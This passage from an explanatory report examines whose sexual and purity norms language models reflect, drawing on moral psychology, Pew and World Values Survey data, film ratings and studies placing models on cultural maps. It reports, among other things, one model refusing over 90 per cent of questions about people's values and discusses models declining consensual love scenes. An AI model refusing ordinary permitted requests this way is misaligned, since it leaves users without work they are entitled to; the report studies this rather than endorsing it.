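# Whose sexual and purity norms do language models carry, and how can this be measured?

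## What are purity norms, and where in a language model could they sit?

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to continue a passage one fragment at a time. Companies turn these models into chat assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, which answer questions and write on request. Sexual morality comes up when people ask the assistants for views on divorce, pornography or homosexuality, and when they ask for love poems, sex education or erotic fiction.

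A model's answers to questions about sex can reflect different norms from those that limit what it will write. Suppose a user asks a model how justifiable homosexuality is, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always), and the model answers 10. The user then asks for a love scene between two consenting adults, and the model declines. The answer matches that of the most permissive respondents in any country, while the refusal looks more like what a strict household or a cautious company would do. The combination might reflect the norms of the people who wrote the training text, the workers who rated the model's replies, or the staff who drafted the developer's rules. It might also match no population at all. Telling these possibilities apart requires some vocabulary from moral psychology and a rough picture of how developers build a chat model.

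### Sexual norms and purity norms

A sexual norm is a rule about which sexual acts, relationships and depictions are acceptable, and for whom. A purity norm is a rule that condemns an act as degrading or contaminating, whether or not the act harms anyone. The two partly overlap. The prohibition of rape is a sexual norm but not a purity norm when it is based on injury and the absence of consent. A religious ban on pork is a purity norm unrelated to sex. The ideal of virginity until marriage is both, as is the condemnation of casual sex or homosexuality when people call these things filthy or defiling.

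Psychologists took the idea of purity from anthropology. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* (Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues, 2022) traces it to interviews that the anthropologist Richard Shweder conducted in Chicago and among Brahmins in India. Both groups condemned unjustified violence, but only the Brahmins condemned a son who ate chicken shortly after his father's death. They spoke of a polluted soul and a defiled body.

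Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph introduced in 2004, grew out of this work. It originally sorted moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The theory holds that evolution prepares people to acquire all of these concerns, and that cultures develop them to different degrees. Purity supposedly began as an aversion to poisonous food and diseased corpses, and later spread to symbolic contamination. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues define it as "intuitions about avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination and degradation".

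In Haidt's best-known example, a brother and sister have consensual, loving, safe sex. Participants called it wrong. When they gave a reason, such as the risk of deformed children, the experimenter pointed out that the story ruled it out, since the siblings used contraception. Eventually the participants ran out of reasons but still condemned the act. Haidt took this "moral dumbfounding" to show that an intuition had produced the verdict and that the reasons came afterwards.

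The current instrument for measuring the foundations is the second Moral Foundations Questionnaire, or MFQ-2, which Atari and colleagues developed with data from 25 populations. It splits fairness into equality and proportionality, giving six foundations with six statements each. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 to 5, and a foundation's score is the average of its six ratings. Three of the purity statements concern sex: that chastity is an important virtue, that the respondent admires people who keep their virginity until marriage, and that the respondent would feel uneasy about an acquaintance with an unusual but harmless fetish. The other three concern the body as a temple, foul language and natural medicines.

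This mixture means that opposite answers can produce the same purity score. A respondent who rates the three sexual statements 5 and the rest 1 scores 3, and so does a respondent who does the reverse. Such patterns are probably uncommon among people, since Atari and colleagues found that the purity statements formed a single construct. We can't assume the same of a model, so it makes sense to look at its answers to the individual statements before the average.

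### The dispute over harm

The psychologist Kurt Gray and his collaborators deny that purity is a separate kind of moral concern. According to their theory of dyadic morality, people condemn an act to the extent that they perceive an intentional agent damaging a vulnerable victim. Gray and Pratt (2024), in *Morality in Our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics*, describe intention, causation and suffering as universal ingredients of this perception, which cultures combine differently. The case of the Brahmin son fits their theory well, because Brahmins believed that the chicken meal kept the father's soul from reaching the afterlife, so in their eyes the act had a victim. In the siblings' case, participants may not believe the experimenter's stipulation that no harm follows, and they can perceive harm as quickly and intuitively as they perceive anything else.

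Gray and colleagues reviewed 158 papers that define moral purity and found about nine different meanings, from avoiding germs to self-control to respecting God. Roughly three quarters of the definitions presented purity, openly or by implication, as wrongdoing without harm, which in their view states only what purity is not. They also cite work in which people's ratings of how impure and how harmful an act is correlate above 0.86. In three experiments reported in *Harm Mediates the Disgust-Immorality Link*, Schein, Ritter and Gray found that disgust predicted condemnation largely because disgusting acts also seemed harmful. In many cases the link vanished once they accounted for perceived harm.

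Schein and Gray apply the argument to politics in *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, a post on the blog of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. They write that conservatives see sex and religion as sources of harm and moralise them for that reason. They mention a Southern Baptist preacher who thanked them for recognising that his congregation opposed gay marriage because it thought gay marriage was harmful. The most recent support comes from *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, by Womick, Kubin and colleagues. Across twelve studies, people's assumptions about who is especially vulnerable, including the divine, usually explained the link between ideology and moral judgement better than the moral foundations did.

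Haidt, Jesse Graham and Peter Ditto answered Schein and Gray on the same SPSP blog. They accept that harm is the most common moral concern, certainly in Western cultures, and that people tend to fill in a victim when none is obvious, but they deny that this reduces all of morality to harm. If conservatives see harm in private acts where liberals see none, that difference still needs explaining, and purity is a candidate. They also object that Gray's side attacks a version of their theory in which each foundation is a sealed mental module, when they claim only that people come prepared to moralise certain classes of concern. Finally, they criticise the experiments for using small samples, of 79 to 111 people, and for counting political moderates as conservatives.

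Another reply to the harm theory is that quantity affects the two kinds of judgement differently. Rottman and Young (2019) found that people judge violence and maltreatment by how much occurs and how often, while their judgements of sacrilege or deviant sex depend far less on quantity. This is hard to explain under the harm theory, because more of a harmful thing should ordinarily be worse. The correlation of 0.86 does little to resolve the dispute, since people may condemn an act because they perceive harm in it, or perceive harm because they already condemn it. The second direction is plausible because both camps accept that people fill in victims. Graham, Atari and colleagues (2023), in *Puritanism needs purity, and moral psychology needs pluralism*, continue to reject any single-principle account, and the debate is unresolved.

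Studies of language models don't need to settle this dispute, because the definition of a purity norm above concerns what a rule says, and someone may hold that rule through disgust, a belief in spiritual injury, or both. The dispute still matters in practice because the reason a model gives for declining a request does not identify the norm. A model that declines because the text "could be harmful" may be applying the same rule that a preacher would explain in terms of sin.

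### Whose norms: WEIRD samples and national surveys

Much of this psychology is based on studies of an unusual group of people. Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan made this point in 2010 and called the group WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. Researchers now tend to treat populations as more or less WEIRD, usually according to their cultural distance from the United States. Using that measure, Atari and colleagues found that less WEIRD populations, such as those of Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Morocco, endorsed purity and loyalty more strongly.

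A claim that a model resembles "Egyptians" or "Americans" depends on how well the sample represents them. In a nationally representative survey, the sample mirrors a country's adult population in age, sex, education and region. Researchers usually draw people or households at random, then weight the answers to correct for groups that responded too rarely. The World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries how justifiable various acts are, aims for this standard. Research using the first version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire relied heavily on volunteers who found an academic website, and its early comparison of East and West used only people who answered in English. Such people are likely to be more educated and more Westernised than others in their countries. For one stage of the MFQ-2 work, Atari and colleagues recruited about 515 people each in the United States,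 Ecuador and China through a commercial panel, matched to national figures for gender, education and age. This is a clear improvement, but a panel of internet users can still miss rural and poor people.

### How developers make a chat model

Practices differ between companies, but the usual sequence has five parts, and a sexual norm could enter at any of them.

1. Developers collect text, mostly from the web, and filter it. The writers of that text bring their own norms, and they are not a cross-section of humanity. The filter adds another layer: a list of banned words meant to remove pornography can also remove sex education and gay community forums.
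2. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of this text, and the training program adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve the predictions. The model picks up how people write about sex, including which acts they mention with disgust. The product is a base model, which continues text but does not dependably behave as an assistant.
3. In preference training, developers typically begin with example conversations and then show pairs of replies to annotators, the people they pay to label text or compare replies. The record of which reply each annotator preferred is the preference data. A second model, the reward model, learns from these data to score replies, and its scores steer the language model. If annotators favour a polite deflection over an explicit scene, or their instructions tell them to, the model learns to deflect.
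4. Developers write rules for the model's behaviour, often in a document known as a model specification. They may use the rules to instruct annotators, to have another model grade replies during training, or as hidden instructions at the start of a conversation. Here a sexual norm can enter as an explicit decision.
5. Many services add moderation filters, separate programs that check the user's request or the model's reply and block what they classify as sexual. The choice of categories and of the threshold for blocking is itself a norm about sexual content.

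There is some evidence that language models distinguish purity concerns from ordinary social convention before developers train them to chat. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared seven base models with their chat-ready versions. For each moral foundation, such as purity, they averaged a model's internal activity on short scenarios illustrating it and subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios. This gave them a direction in the model's internal space that represents the foundation. They then scored Reddit posts, which people had already labelled by moral concern, along each direction. In all seven base models, posts about each of the five original foundations scored differently from a baseline of ordinary social convention. The widest gap was for purity in the base model Qwen2.5-7B, at 0.71 standard deviations. Later training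 widened the purity gap in Mistral-7B but narrowed the gaps for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B.

So a model acquires the concept of purity during pretraining, before any annotator or policy writer influences it. Having the concept doesn't mean the model holds the norm, since it needs some representation of purity just to describe what a devout person believes. But the representation does affect answers. When Yu and colleagues artificially strengthened the direction for a moral foundation, the model's MFQ-2 score for that foundation rose almost in proportion in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. They also interpret the separate directions as support for moral foundations theory over the harm account. This is less convincing, because models learn from what people write, and Gray and colleagues accept that purity is a theme in moral rhetoric. They disagree about the psychology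 behind that rhetoric.

### Stated judgement, attributed judgement and conduct

Researchers can observe a model's sexual norms in three ways, and each needs its own name.

A stated judgement is the answer a model gives when a user asks for its own view of an act, such as the 10 for homosexuality in the opening example.

An attributed judgement is a model's report of what some population thinks, such as its answer when a user asks how most adults in Egypt would rate homosexuality. It should be tested for accuracy, because a model can correctly report widespread disapproval without making that judgement itself. In *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models*, Howard, Su and Fraser (2026) studied a variant of this with models that read images. They showed the models the same person in different settings, such as a church, a mosque or a Hindu temple, asked what that person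 values, and compared the pattern of answers with MFQ-2 and World Values Survey results.

Conduct is whether a model complies with a request, softens the content, lectures the user or refuses, as when it declines the love scene. A study of the values a model attributes to people can end up measuring its conduct instead. When Howard and colleagues asked about people's values, one model, Gemma-4-31B-it, refused more than 90 per cent of the questions. Those refusals are evidence of its conduct, but they provide almost no evidence of which values it would have attributed to anyone.

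The distinction matters because each result can come from a different part of the system. A stated judgement may come mostly from the training text and the annotators, while a refusal may come from a written rule. If a moderation filter blocked the love scene, the language model may still have written it.

### Refusal without purity

A restriction on sexual content is not by itself evidence of a purity norm. A company may refuse erotic scenes because it cannot verify that its users are adults, or because a request leaves a character's age unclear. It may also worry about consent, since a model that can write sex scenes for a novelist can also write them about a real classmate or colleague. Laws on obscenity and on minors' access to pornography differ between countries, and one strict rule everywhere costs less than many local ones. A restriction can also protect the company's reputation with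 employers, schools and app stores, which are customers or gatekeepers, because few of them want an assistant that writes erotica.

These motives would produce different patterns of refusal. If the aim is to protect children, the model should stop refusing when the characters are plainly in their forties and the service has checked the user's age. Concern for real people's consent is no reason to refuse a scene between fictional characters. If the model still refuses under all these conditions but will write a graphic stabbing, a purity norm is a better explanation, though a blunt legal or commercial rule could also explain the refusal. Reputation is the hardest motive to separate from a purity norm, because a firm that avoids erotica for fear of offending customers is enforcing those customers' purity norms, whatever its own staff believe.

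## How do attitudes to sex and violence differ between countries?

Attitudes to homosexuality differ widely between countries, so a company that wants to avoid offending its customers has to decide which customers to prioritise. In Nigeria, 96 per cent of adults call homosexuality morally unacceptable, compared with 5 per cent in Sweden. Countries disagree much less about most violent acts, but more about violent films and pictures. Researchers use such surveys to test whose views a model's answers resemble, so any weakness in the survey data also weakens claims about models.

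### Pew's 25-country survey

The newest large comparison is the Pew Research Center's *In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2026). Pew, an American polling organisation, surveyed nationally representative samples totalling more than 30,000 adults between January and May 2025. It asked them about the morality of their fellow citizens and about nine behaviours: extramarital affairs, viewing pornography, homosexuality, abortion, divorce, contraception, drinking alcohol, gambling and using marijuana.

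Respondents could call each behaviour morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. American respondents saw "morally wrong" instead of "morally unacceptable". Pew did not ask about pornography in India.

In Australia, 25 per cent called gambling acceptable and another 43 per cent chose the third option, that it was not a moral issue. A yes-or-no question would have merged these two groups. Few Americans chose the third option for affairs. FOX 13 Seattle's *When it comes to morality, there's one thing almost all Americans think* (2026) reports that 90 per cent called them wrong, 2 per cent acceptable and 5 per cent not a moral issue.

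The table gives the percentage of adults who called each behaviour unacceptable in eight of the countries, and how Pew reached them.

| Country | Affairs | Pornography | Homosexuality | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 55 | 28 | 5 | telephone |
| Sweden | 77 | 36 | 5 | telephone |
| Spain | 65 | 45 | 7 | telephone |
| Japan | 65 | 20 | 21 | telephone |
| Brazil | 77 | 68 | 28 | face to face |
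| United States | 90 | 52 | 39 | mostly online |
| Kenya | 70 | 72 | 80 | face to face |
| Nigeria | 83 | 85 | 96 | face to face |

Affairs drew the most disapproval, with a median of 77 per cent across the 25 countries and a majority in every country. The median was about 49 per cent for pornography and 28 per cent for homosexuality. Of these three, countries differed least on affairs and most on homosexuality. The gap between the strictest and most lenient countries was 39 points for affairs (France to Indonesia and Turkey), 65 for pornography (Japan to Indonesia and Nigeria) and 91 for homosexuality. The gap was nearly as wide for abortion, from 5 per cent disapproval in Sweden to 93 per cent in Indonesia.

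Some of these gaps may reflect how Pew conducted the interviews. People tend to give an interviewer the answer they consider respectable, which survey researchers call social desirability bias, and are usually more candid when they answer on a screen. This bias would inflate disapproval of homosexuality where most people condemn it and reduce disapproval where most accept it, so the true gap between countries could be smaller than the measured one. Pew interviewed people face to face in seven of the eight countries where more than 45 per cent condemned homosexuality; the exception was South Korea.

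But the interview method can't explain most of the difference. Interviewers also met respondents in person in Argentina, Mexico and Brazil, where 19, 24 and 28 per cent disapproved. In South Korea, where they interviewed people by telephone, 56 per cent disapproved.

### No single scale from strict to permissive

The Pew figures don't support ranking countries on a single scale from strict to permissive and placing a model on it. In Spain, 7 per cent of adults condemn homosexuality and 45 per cent condemn viewing pornography, so at least 38 per cent condemn pornography but not homosexuality. Pornography drew more disapproval than homosexuality in 18 of the 24 countries with both figures. The exceptions were Indonesia, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, South Korea and Turkey.

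Many Spaniards, Italians and Canadians would probably see no inconsistency in a model that speaks warmly of gay relationships but refuses to write erotica, because they accept such relationships but disapprove of pornography. The comparison is imperfect, since viewing pornography and writing a love scene are different acts.

Other countries' rankings vary just as much by issue. In Sweden, 77 per cent condemn affairs, compared with 70 per cent in Kenya, but Swedes are far less likely than Kenyans to condemn homosexuality. In Turkey, 80 per cent object to homosexuality but only 17 per cent to divorce. India has the highest disapproval of divorce, at 65 per cent, and ranks fifth on homosexuality. The United States ranks third in disapproval of affairs, behind Indonesia and Turkey, but eleventh of 24 on pornography, ninth on homosexuality and thirteenth on contraception.

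The mismatch may arise partly because the items involve different kinds of wrong, though Pew did not ask people why they disapproved. An affair normally breaks a promise and hurts a spouse, so someone can condemn it without holding any purity norm. Homosexuality between consenting adults has no such obvious victim, which makes it a better indicator of purity norms, although the dispute over perceived harm applies here too. Pornography is harder to place, since some critics object to lust or indecency and others to the treatment of performers. Harsh answers about affairs are therefore weak evidence that a model holds purity norms, and they would match the majority view almost anywhere.

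### Divisions within countries

National percentages also hide large groups with different views. In the United States, 59 per cent of Protestants call homosexuality morally wrong, the same share as in India as a whole. Among American Catholics, 34 per cent do, the same share as in Hungary. A model whose answers are close to the American average may therefore not reflect the views of either group.

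Women are more likely than men to object to pornography in nearly all the countries. In the United States, 58 per cent of women and 47 per cent of men object to it, and the gap is 22 percentage points in both Spain and South Korea. In many countries, though, men are more likely than women to object to homosexuality. In Greece, 40 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women object to it, and in Britain 20 per cent of men and 11 per cent of women do.

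Older adults are generally stricter about pornography and homosexuality, but younger adults are somewhat stricter about affairs. In Canada, 85 per cent of adults under 40 condemn affairs, compared with 73 per cent of those aged 40 and over. This fits the idea that people judge affairs mainly as betrayal. If sexual morality had loosened across the board, younger adults should be more lenient about affairs too.

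People with less education are more likely to disapprove of nearly all nine behaviours. In the report's clearest example, 70 per cent of adults in Mexico without a secondary education object to marijuana, against 39 per cent of the rest. Samples of online volunteers include too many educated people, so they will probably make a country look more permissive than it is.

People who say religion is very important in their lives are also generally stricter. But a person's religious affiliation predicts little about their views unless you also know their country. For example, 93 per cent of Muslims in Indonesia disapprove of abortion, compared with a third of Muslims in Israel. Among European Christians, disapproval ranges from 7 per cent in Sweden to 40 per cent in Spain. Most people with no religious affiliation in Brazil and South Africa call abortion wrong, compared with about a tenth or fewer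 across Europe.

### Changes over time

Pew asked several of the same questions in 22 of these countries in 2013. Since then, disapproval of divorce has fallen in half of those 22 countries, with the largest drop in Kenya, from 59 to 30 per cent. In India it rose from 53 to 65 per cent, largely because more women came to disapprove. Disapproval of homosexuality and abortion fell in several countries, while disapproval of affairs and contraception rose in some countries and fell in others.

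An older series uses a different question, whether society should accept homosexuality. Pew Research Center (2020) found that the share who said yes rose by 21 points in South Africa and 19 in South Korea between 2002 and 2019. In the United States it rose from 49 per cent in 2007 to 72 per cent in 2019. That 72 per cent and the 39 per cent of Americans who called homosexuality morally wrong in 2025 add up to more than 100, so unless opinion has hardened since 2019, about one American in ten or more considers homosexuality wrong but thinks society should accept it. Researchers who ask a model one of these questions cannot score its answer against survey responses to the other.

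Britain has changed even more. The share of the public that considered homosexuality justifiable rose from 12 per cent in 1981 to 33 per cent in 2009 and 66 per cent in 2022, according to World Values Survey data reported by The Conversation. A model trained on several decades of British writing would have learned from periods with very different majority views, so a comparison with "British opinion" needs to specify the year.

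### Sexual acts and violent acts in the World Values Survey

Pew's nine behaviours include no violence. The best source for attitudes to violence is the World Values Survey (WVS), in which respondents rate 19 acts from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). The acts include homosexuality, prostitution, abortion, divorce, sex before marriage and casual sex, as well as a man beating his wife, parents beating children, violence against other people, political violence, terrorism and the death penalty.

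The newest available data from the World Values Survey come from its seventh wave, which ran from 2017 to 2022. A final update in April 2024 added India (surveyed in 2023) and Uzbekistan. Combined with the European Values Study, a partner project, the seventh wave covers more than 156,000 respondents in 92 countries and regions. The eighth wave began in January 2024 and is due to run through 2026. Fieldwork for the European Values Study's next round started in December 2025, according to its *Survey 2026*.

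Published percentages from this survey depend on where each publisher cuts the scale. Our World in Data's *Share of people who think homosexuality is never or rarely justified* (2025) counts answers from 1 to 4 together. Someone who answers 4 because homosexuality seems mostly wrong but sometimes excusable is therefore grouped with someone who answers 1. These figures aren't interchangeable with Pew's, which come from asking people to choose among three descriptions.

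Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, compared how much countries disagree about each act. They took the seventh-wave answers from 55 countries, rescaled them to run from −1 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable), and averaged them within each country. They measured disagreement by the standard deviation, or spread, of the country averages. The averages varied widely on casual sex and divorce, and less on violence against other people.

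A later analysis of the same survey also points to sex as an area of unusual disagreement. *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"* (2025) covers about 147,000 people in 88 countries and up to 243 survey questions. For each question, the study calculates how much of the variation in answers lies between countries:

share between countries = variance between countries ÷ (variance between countries + variance within countries)

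Sexuality and religious values were among the areas where culture mattered most, while economic values and the qualities people want in children varied less between countries. The study counts differences between countries as large if they account for more than 15 per cent of the variation, so a subject can count as strongly cultural even when 80 per cent of the variation is among people in the same country.

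Regional averages also hide large differences between countries. Ramezani and Xu found a correlation of 0.94 between European and North American moral ratings, which suggests a common Western outlook. Yet Euronews (2023) reported, from the values surveys, that 87 per cent of Icelanders accept homosexuality but only 7 per cent of Romanians and about 9 per cent of Russians. Pew's 2025 survey included neither Romania nor Russia, and the highest disapproval it found in Europe was 34 per cent, in Hungary. Caution may partly explain the Russian figure. The values surveys' interviewers mostly visit people at home, and Russia has some of the harshest anti-gay laws in the world, so tolerant Russians have reason to hide their views from a stranger.

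Countries agree more closely on violence partly because of the scale. If nearly everyone answers 1 or 2, country averages cannot be far apart, even if people would treat actual cases very differently. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026), for example, tabulates the answers of 2,012 residents of Singapore. Terrorism and wife-beating averaged 1.3, political violence 1.5 and violence against other people 1.6, while casual sex averaged 2.8, homosexuality 3.4 and sex before marriage 4.0. These averages are approximate and may be slightly low, because codes for missing answers seem to have been left in the data.

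Individual Singaporeans' answers also varied more on homosexuality (standard deviation about 3.0) than on wife-beating (about 1.1). With that much variation, the average of 3.4 out of ten for homosexuality reflects many people choosing the bottom of the scale and a sizeable minority choosing the middle or the top, rather than general mild disapproval.

Two of the violent acts break the pattern. Parents beating children averaged 3.3 in Singapore, about the same as homosexuality, and the death penalty averaged 4.7, the highest of all 19 items. People seem to judge violence differently when a parent or the state inflicts it as punishment. Views on such punishment don't always follow views on sex. In an analysis of about 20 countries by King's College London, the United Kingdom was among the most accepting of homosexuality, casual sex and divorce, but more favourable to capital punishment than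 several comparable countries.

A low average can conceal a large minority, as it does with attitudes to wife-beating. MPR News' *Alarming number of women think spousal abuse is sometimes OK* (2015) reports that in the survey's 2010–2014 wave, at least a third of men in 29 countries said that a husband could be justified in beating his wife. In 19 countries, at least a third of women agreed. If a third of respondents answer 3 and everyone else answers 1, the national average is below 1.7, which looks like near-universal condemnation.

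The Demographic and Health Surveys, which are household surveys covering many low- and middle-income countries, ask more concrete questions. Respondents are asked whether a husband is justified in hitting his wife if she goes out without telling him, neglects the children, argues with him, refuses to have sex or burns the food. A person who rejects wife-beating in general may accept it for one of these reasons, so results from the two kinds of survey are not comparable. The item on refusing sex links attitudes to sex and violence, since agreement implies that a wife owes her husband sex and that he may hit her for refusing. It is less clear why countries differ on such questions. Serrano Montilla (2020) points out that most multi-country research has concentrated on individual traits, such as age and education, and that few studies examine national conditions.

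Translation adds further uncertainty. "Casual sex" or "political violence" may bring different acts to mind in Arabic, Hindi and English. Some psychologists want statistical proof that a measure works the same way in each culture before anyone compares the scores. *The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) argues that this requirement is rarely appropriate in comparative psychology. Either way, wording could explain a difference of five points, but not the 91-point difference on homosexuality.

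### Film ratings and harmful content online

Approving of an act is different from tolerating its depiction. Readers of crime novels don't approve of murder, and a couple with an active sex life may object to nudity on television. Requests to a chat model mostly concern depictions, so evidence about attitudes to depictions is especially relevant to what models will write.

People can want to restrict such material for different reasons. *Perceived offensiveness to the self, not that to others*, an American study, found that support for censoring sexual, alcohol-related and violent media was higher among people who thought the material harmed other viewers and among people it personally offended. Material can offend someone without harming anyone, so personal offence is closer to a purity norm than concern about harm is, although it can involve anger as well as disgust.

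Film ratings allow a rough comparison of national rules because boards in many countries classify the same films. Price, Palsson and Gentile examined more than 1,000 films for which two American review services had measured the sex, violence and profanity. They estimated how much weight each country gives each kind of content when assigning a mature rating. The United States and Asian countries gave the most weight to sex. Scandinavian countries gave the least weight to sex and the most to violence. Among English-speaking countries, the United States gave the least weight to violence. The researchers found this puzzling because the evidence of harm to children is strongest for violent content.

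In *Which countries care most about sex in movies?*, the film researcher Stephen Follows repeated the exercise with 5,918 films released between 2000 and 2023 and ratings from 44 countries. He converted each rating to a number and correlated it with the amount of sexual content in the film. A correlation of 1 would mean that ratings rise in perfect step with sexual content, and 0 would mean that the two are unrelated. Japan had the highest correlation, at 0.59, followed by Singapore at 0.56. The correlation was 0.44 in both the United States and the United Kingdom, 0.28 in both Germany and France, and 0.16 in Sweden.

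In a companion analysis of violence, Follows found nearly the reverse order. Norway scored 0.74, Sweden 0.71, the United Kingdom 0.50, and Singapore and the United Arab Emirates 0.37 each.

The two studies agree about Scandinavia and much of Asia, but they differ on the United States, which is unexceptional in Follows's figures and scores below Canada and Ireland on sex. The methods may account for this. Follows correlated ratings with one kind of content at a time, which measures how closely ratings track that content, not how strict they are. A board that gave its adult rating to nearly every film would score close to zero. Some countries also cut scenes before release, but Follows measured the American and British versions, so a strict censor that cut a scene and then gave the film a mild rating would look relaxed. He expects this effect to be small.

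Even so, film ratings don't always match public opinion. Japan had the lowest disapproval of pornography in Pew's survey, at 20 per cent, yet its film ratings follow sexual content more closely than other countries' ratings do. Nearly all Singaporeans condemn most kinds of violence, yet violence has an unusually weak influence on their country's film ratings. This is partly because ratings exist mainly to protect children, while Pew asked about the morality of viewing pornography in general.

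*Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021) is the most direct comparison of ordinary internet users' views. The researchers surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries about 66 kinds of content, from spam to child exploitation. Respondents imagined seeing an example on Facebook, then stated how much they would fine the person who posted it and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. The researchers put the sums on a common scale, averaged the two for each kind of content, and ranked the results within each country.

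The table gives the median rank of violent and of sexual content, where 1 is the most severe and 66 the least. Most material involving children falls into a separate category.

| Country | Violence | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23 | 32 |
| Brazil | 27 | 39.5 |
| Vietnam | 40 | 43.5 |
| Turkey | 41 | 37.5 |
| Indonesia | 42 | 37.5 |
| India | 43 | 30.5 |
| Philippines | 46 | 32 |
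| Egypt | 43 | 21.5 |

American and Brazilian users considered violent content worse than sexual content. Egyptian users considered sexual content much worse, and Indian and Filipino users leaned the same way. The ranks exaggerate these differences somewhat. Jiang and colleagues found that severity grows exponentially towards the top of the list, so neighbouring ranks in the middle differ little in severity. They fitted the curve y = Ae^(kx), where y is severity and x is the rank counted from the bottom. For Egypt, k is 0.024, so a gap of 21.5 ranks makes the typical sexual item about 1.7 times as severe as the typical violent one. For the United States, where k is 0.029, the typical violent item is about 1.3 times as severe as the typical sexual one.

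Countries disagreed widely over individual items about both sex and violence. The highest and lowest country rankings were 43 places apart for adult sexual activity and for sexually explicit language, and 39 places apart for pictures of mutilated people. The near-consensus on violent acts in the World Values Survey therefore does not extend to violent images. These gaps are partly due to the ranking method, which separates items even when respondents consider them almost equally bad.

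The samples are also small. Each person rated a random half of the list, which left about 100 ratings per item in each country, all from users of one platform. Professional translators prepared the questionnaire, but the 66 categories came from the rules of social media companies, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that people elsewhere may categorize harm differently. They warn against explaining a country's ranking by its supposed cultural values, because they did not ask participants to explain their ratings.

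Users in the United States ranked violent content as worse than sexual content, whereas Price and colleagues found that American film ratings give unusual weight to sex and little to violence. This may be partly because a photograph of a mutilated body is more disturbing than a film gunfight, and because rating boards consider what is suitable for children. But American rules on sexual content may also be stricter, relative to those on violence, than many Americans would choose.

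## Whose answers do models give to questions about sexual morality and purity?

Most language models answer survey questions about sex more like people in rich Western countries than like people elsewhere. On homosexuality, some models are more permissive than the average respondent in any country. There is less evidence on purity, and some of it conflicts. All of this evidence concerns the judgements models state, not how they behave.

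### Early comparisons across many countries

In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) objected that AI researchers compared models with "humans" as though people everywhere thought alike. They asked OpenAI's GPT questions from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, collected 1,000 answers to each, and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 countries. The cleaned data had 262 variables, on subjects including religion, the family, corruption and migration.

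GPT's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. They were farthest from those of Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. The researchers also measured how well GPT's answers tracked each country's averages. Among the 49 countries with data on cultural distance from the United States, the resemblance was weaker for more distant countries (r = −0.70). It was more strongly correlated with income per head and the UN Human Development Index (r = 0.85 for each), so GPT's answers may resemble those of rich countries in general as much as American ones.

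These results provide little information about sex in particular. The 262 variables cover many subjects, and the ones the researchers analysed separately concern happiness, trust, economic values and political attitudes. GPT was also an outlier from all the human populations on two of the twenty main patterns of variation in the data, so even the population closest to it was not always very similar.

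Sexual attitudes play a larger part in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023), which the researchers later updated with newer models. They placed five GPT models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which charts countries on two axes. One runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance and political participation. The other runs from traditional to secular values.

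A country's position on the map depends on ten indicators. Eight cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, national pride, political priorities, and whether children should learn independence or obedience. The other two measure how justifiable people consider homosexuality and abortion. A statistical method called principal component analysis puts the ten on a common scale and finds the two weighted combinations that best separate the countries. Greater acceptance of homosexuality moves a country towards the self-expression end of the map, and greater acceptance of abortion moves it towards the secular end.

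Sexual attitudes therefore help determine a model's position on the map. If a model always rates homosexuality 10 out of 10, it moves towards Sweden and the Netherlands whatever it answers about trust or happiness. A Nordic position partly reflects that one answer, so the two are not separate pieces of evidence. The position alone is also not enough to infer the answer, because two models can share a position and still disagree about homosexuality.

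Tao and colleagues measured the straight-line distance on the map between each model and each of 107 countries and territories:

d = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²)

x is the position on the survival–self-expression axis, and y is the position on the traditional–secular axis. The table gives the two nearest and two farthest places for four of the models.

| Model | Nearest | Farthest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Sweden (0.24), Norway (0.58) | Jordan (5.14), Libya (5.04) |
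| GPT-4 | Australia (0.86), Iceland (0.97) | Jordan (4.19), Moldova (4.17) |
| GPT-4-turbo | Netherlands (0.21), Switzerland (0.28) | Jordan (4.34), Libya (4.22) |
| GPT-4o | Finland (0.20), Andorra (0.21) | Jordan (4.10), Libya (4.00) |

All five models leaned towards self-expression. They differed more on the traditional–secular axis, where GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o were relatively secular, GPT-4-turbo was more traditional, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 were close to the world average.

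The researchers' standard prompt began "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question", with small variations such as "typical person" or "world citizen". This complicates the result, because the prompt is not quite a request for the model's own view. A model that followed the instruction literally would answer with its estimate of the world's average opinion and should land near the middle of the map, but GPT-4o landed next to Finland.

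Perhaps the models ignored the opening line and gave their usual answers. Or perhaps their picture of an average human is Western. *Which Humans?* found some evidence for the second explanation. When asked how an average person might complete sentences beginning "I am", GPT mostly listed personal traits, as people in WEIRD countries do. People elsewhere more often mention family ties and social roles.

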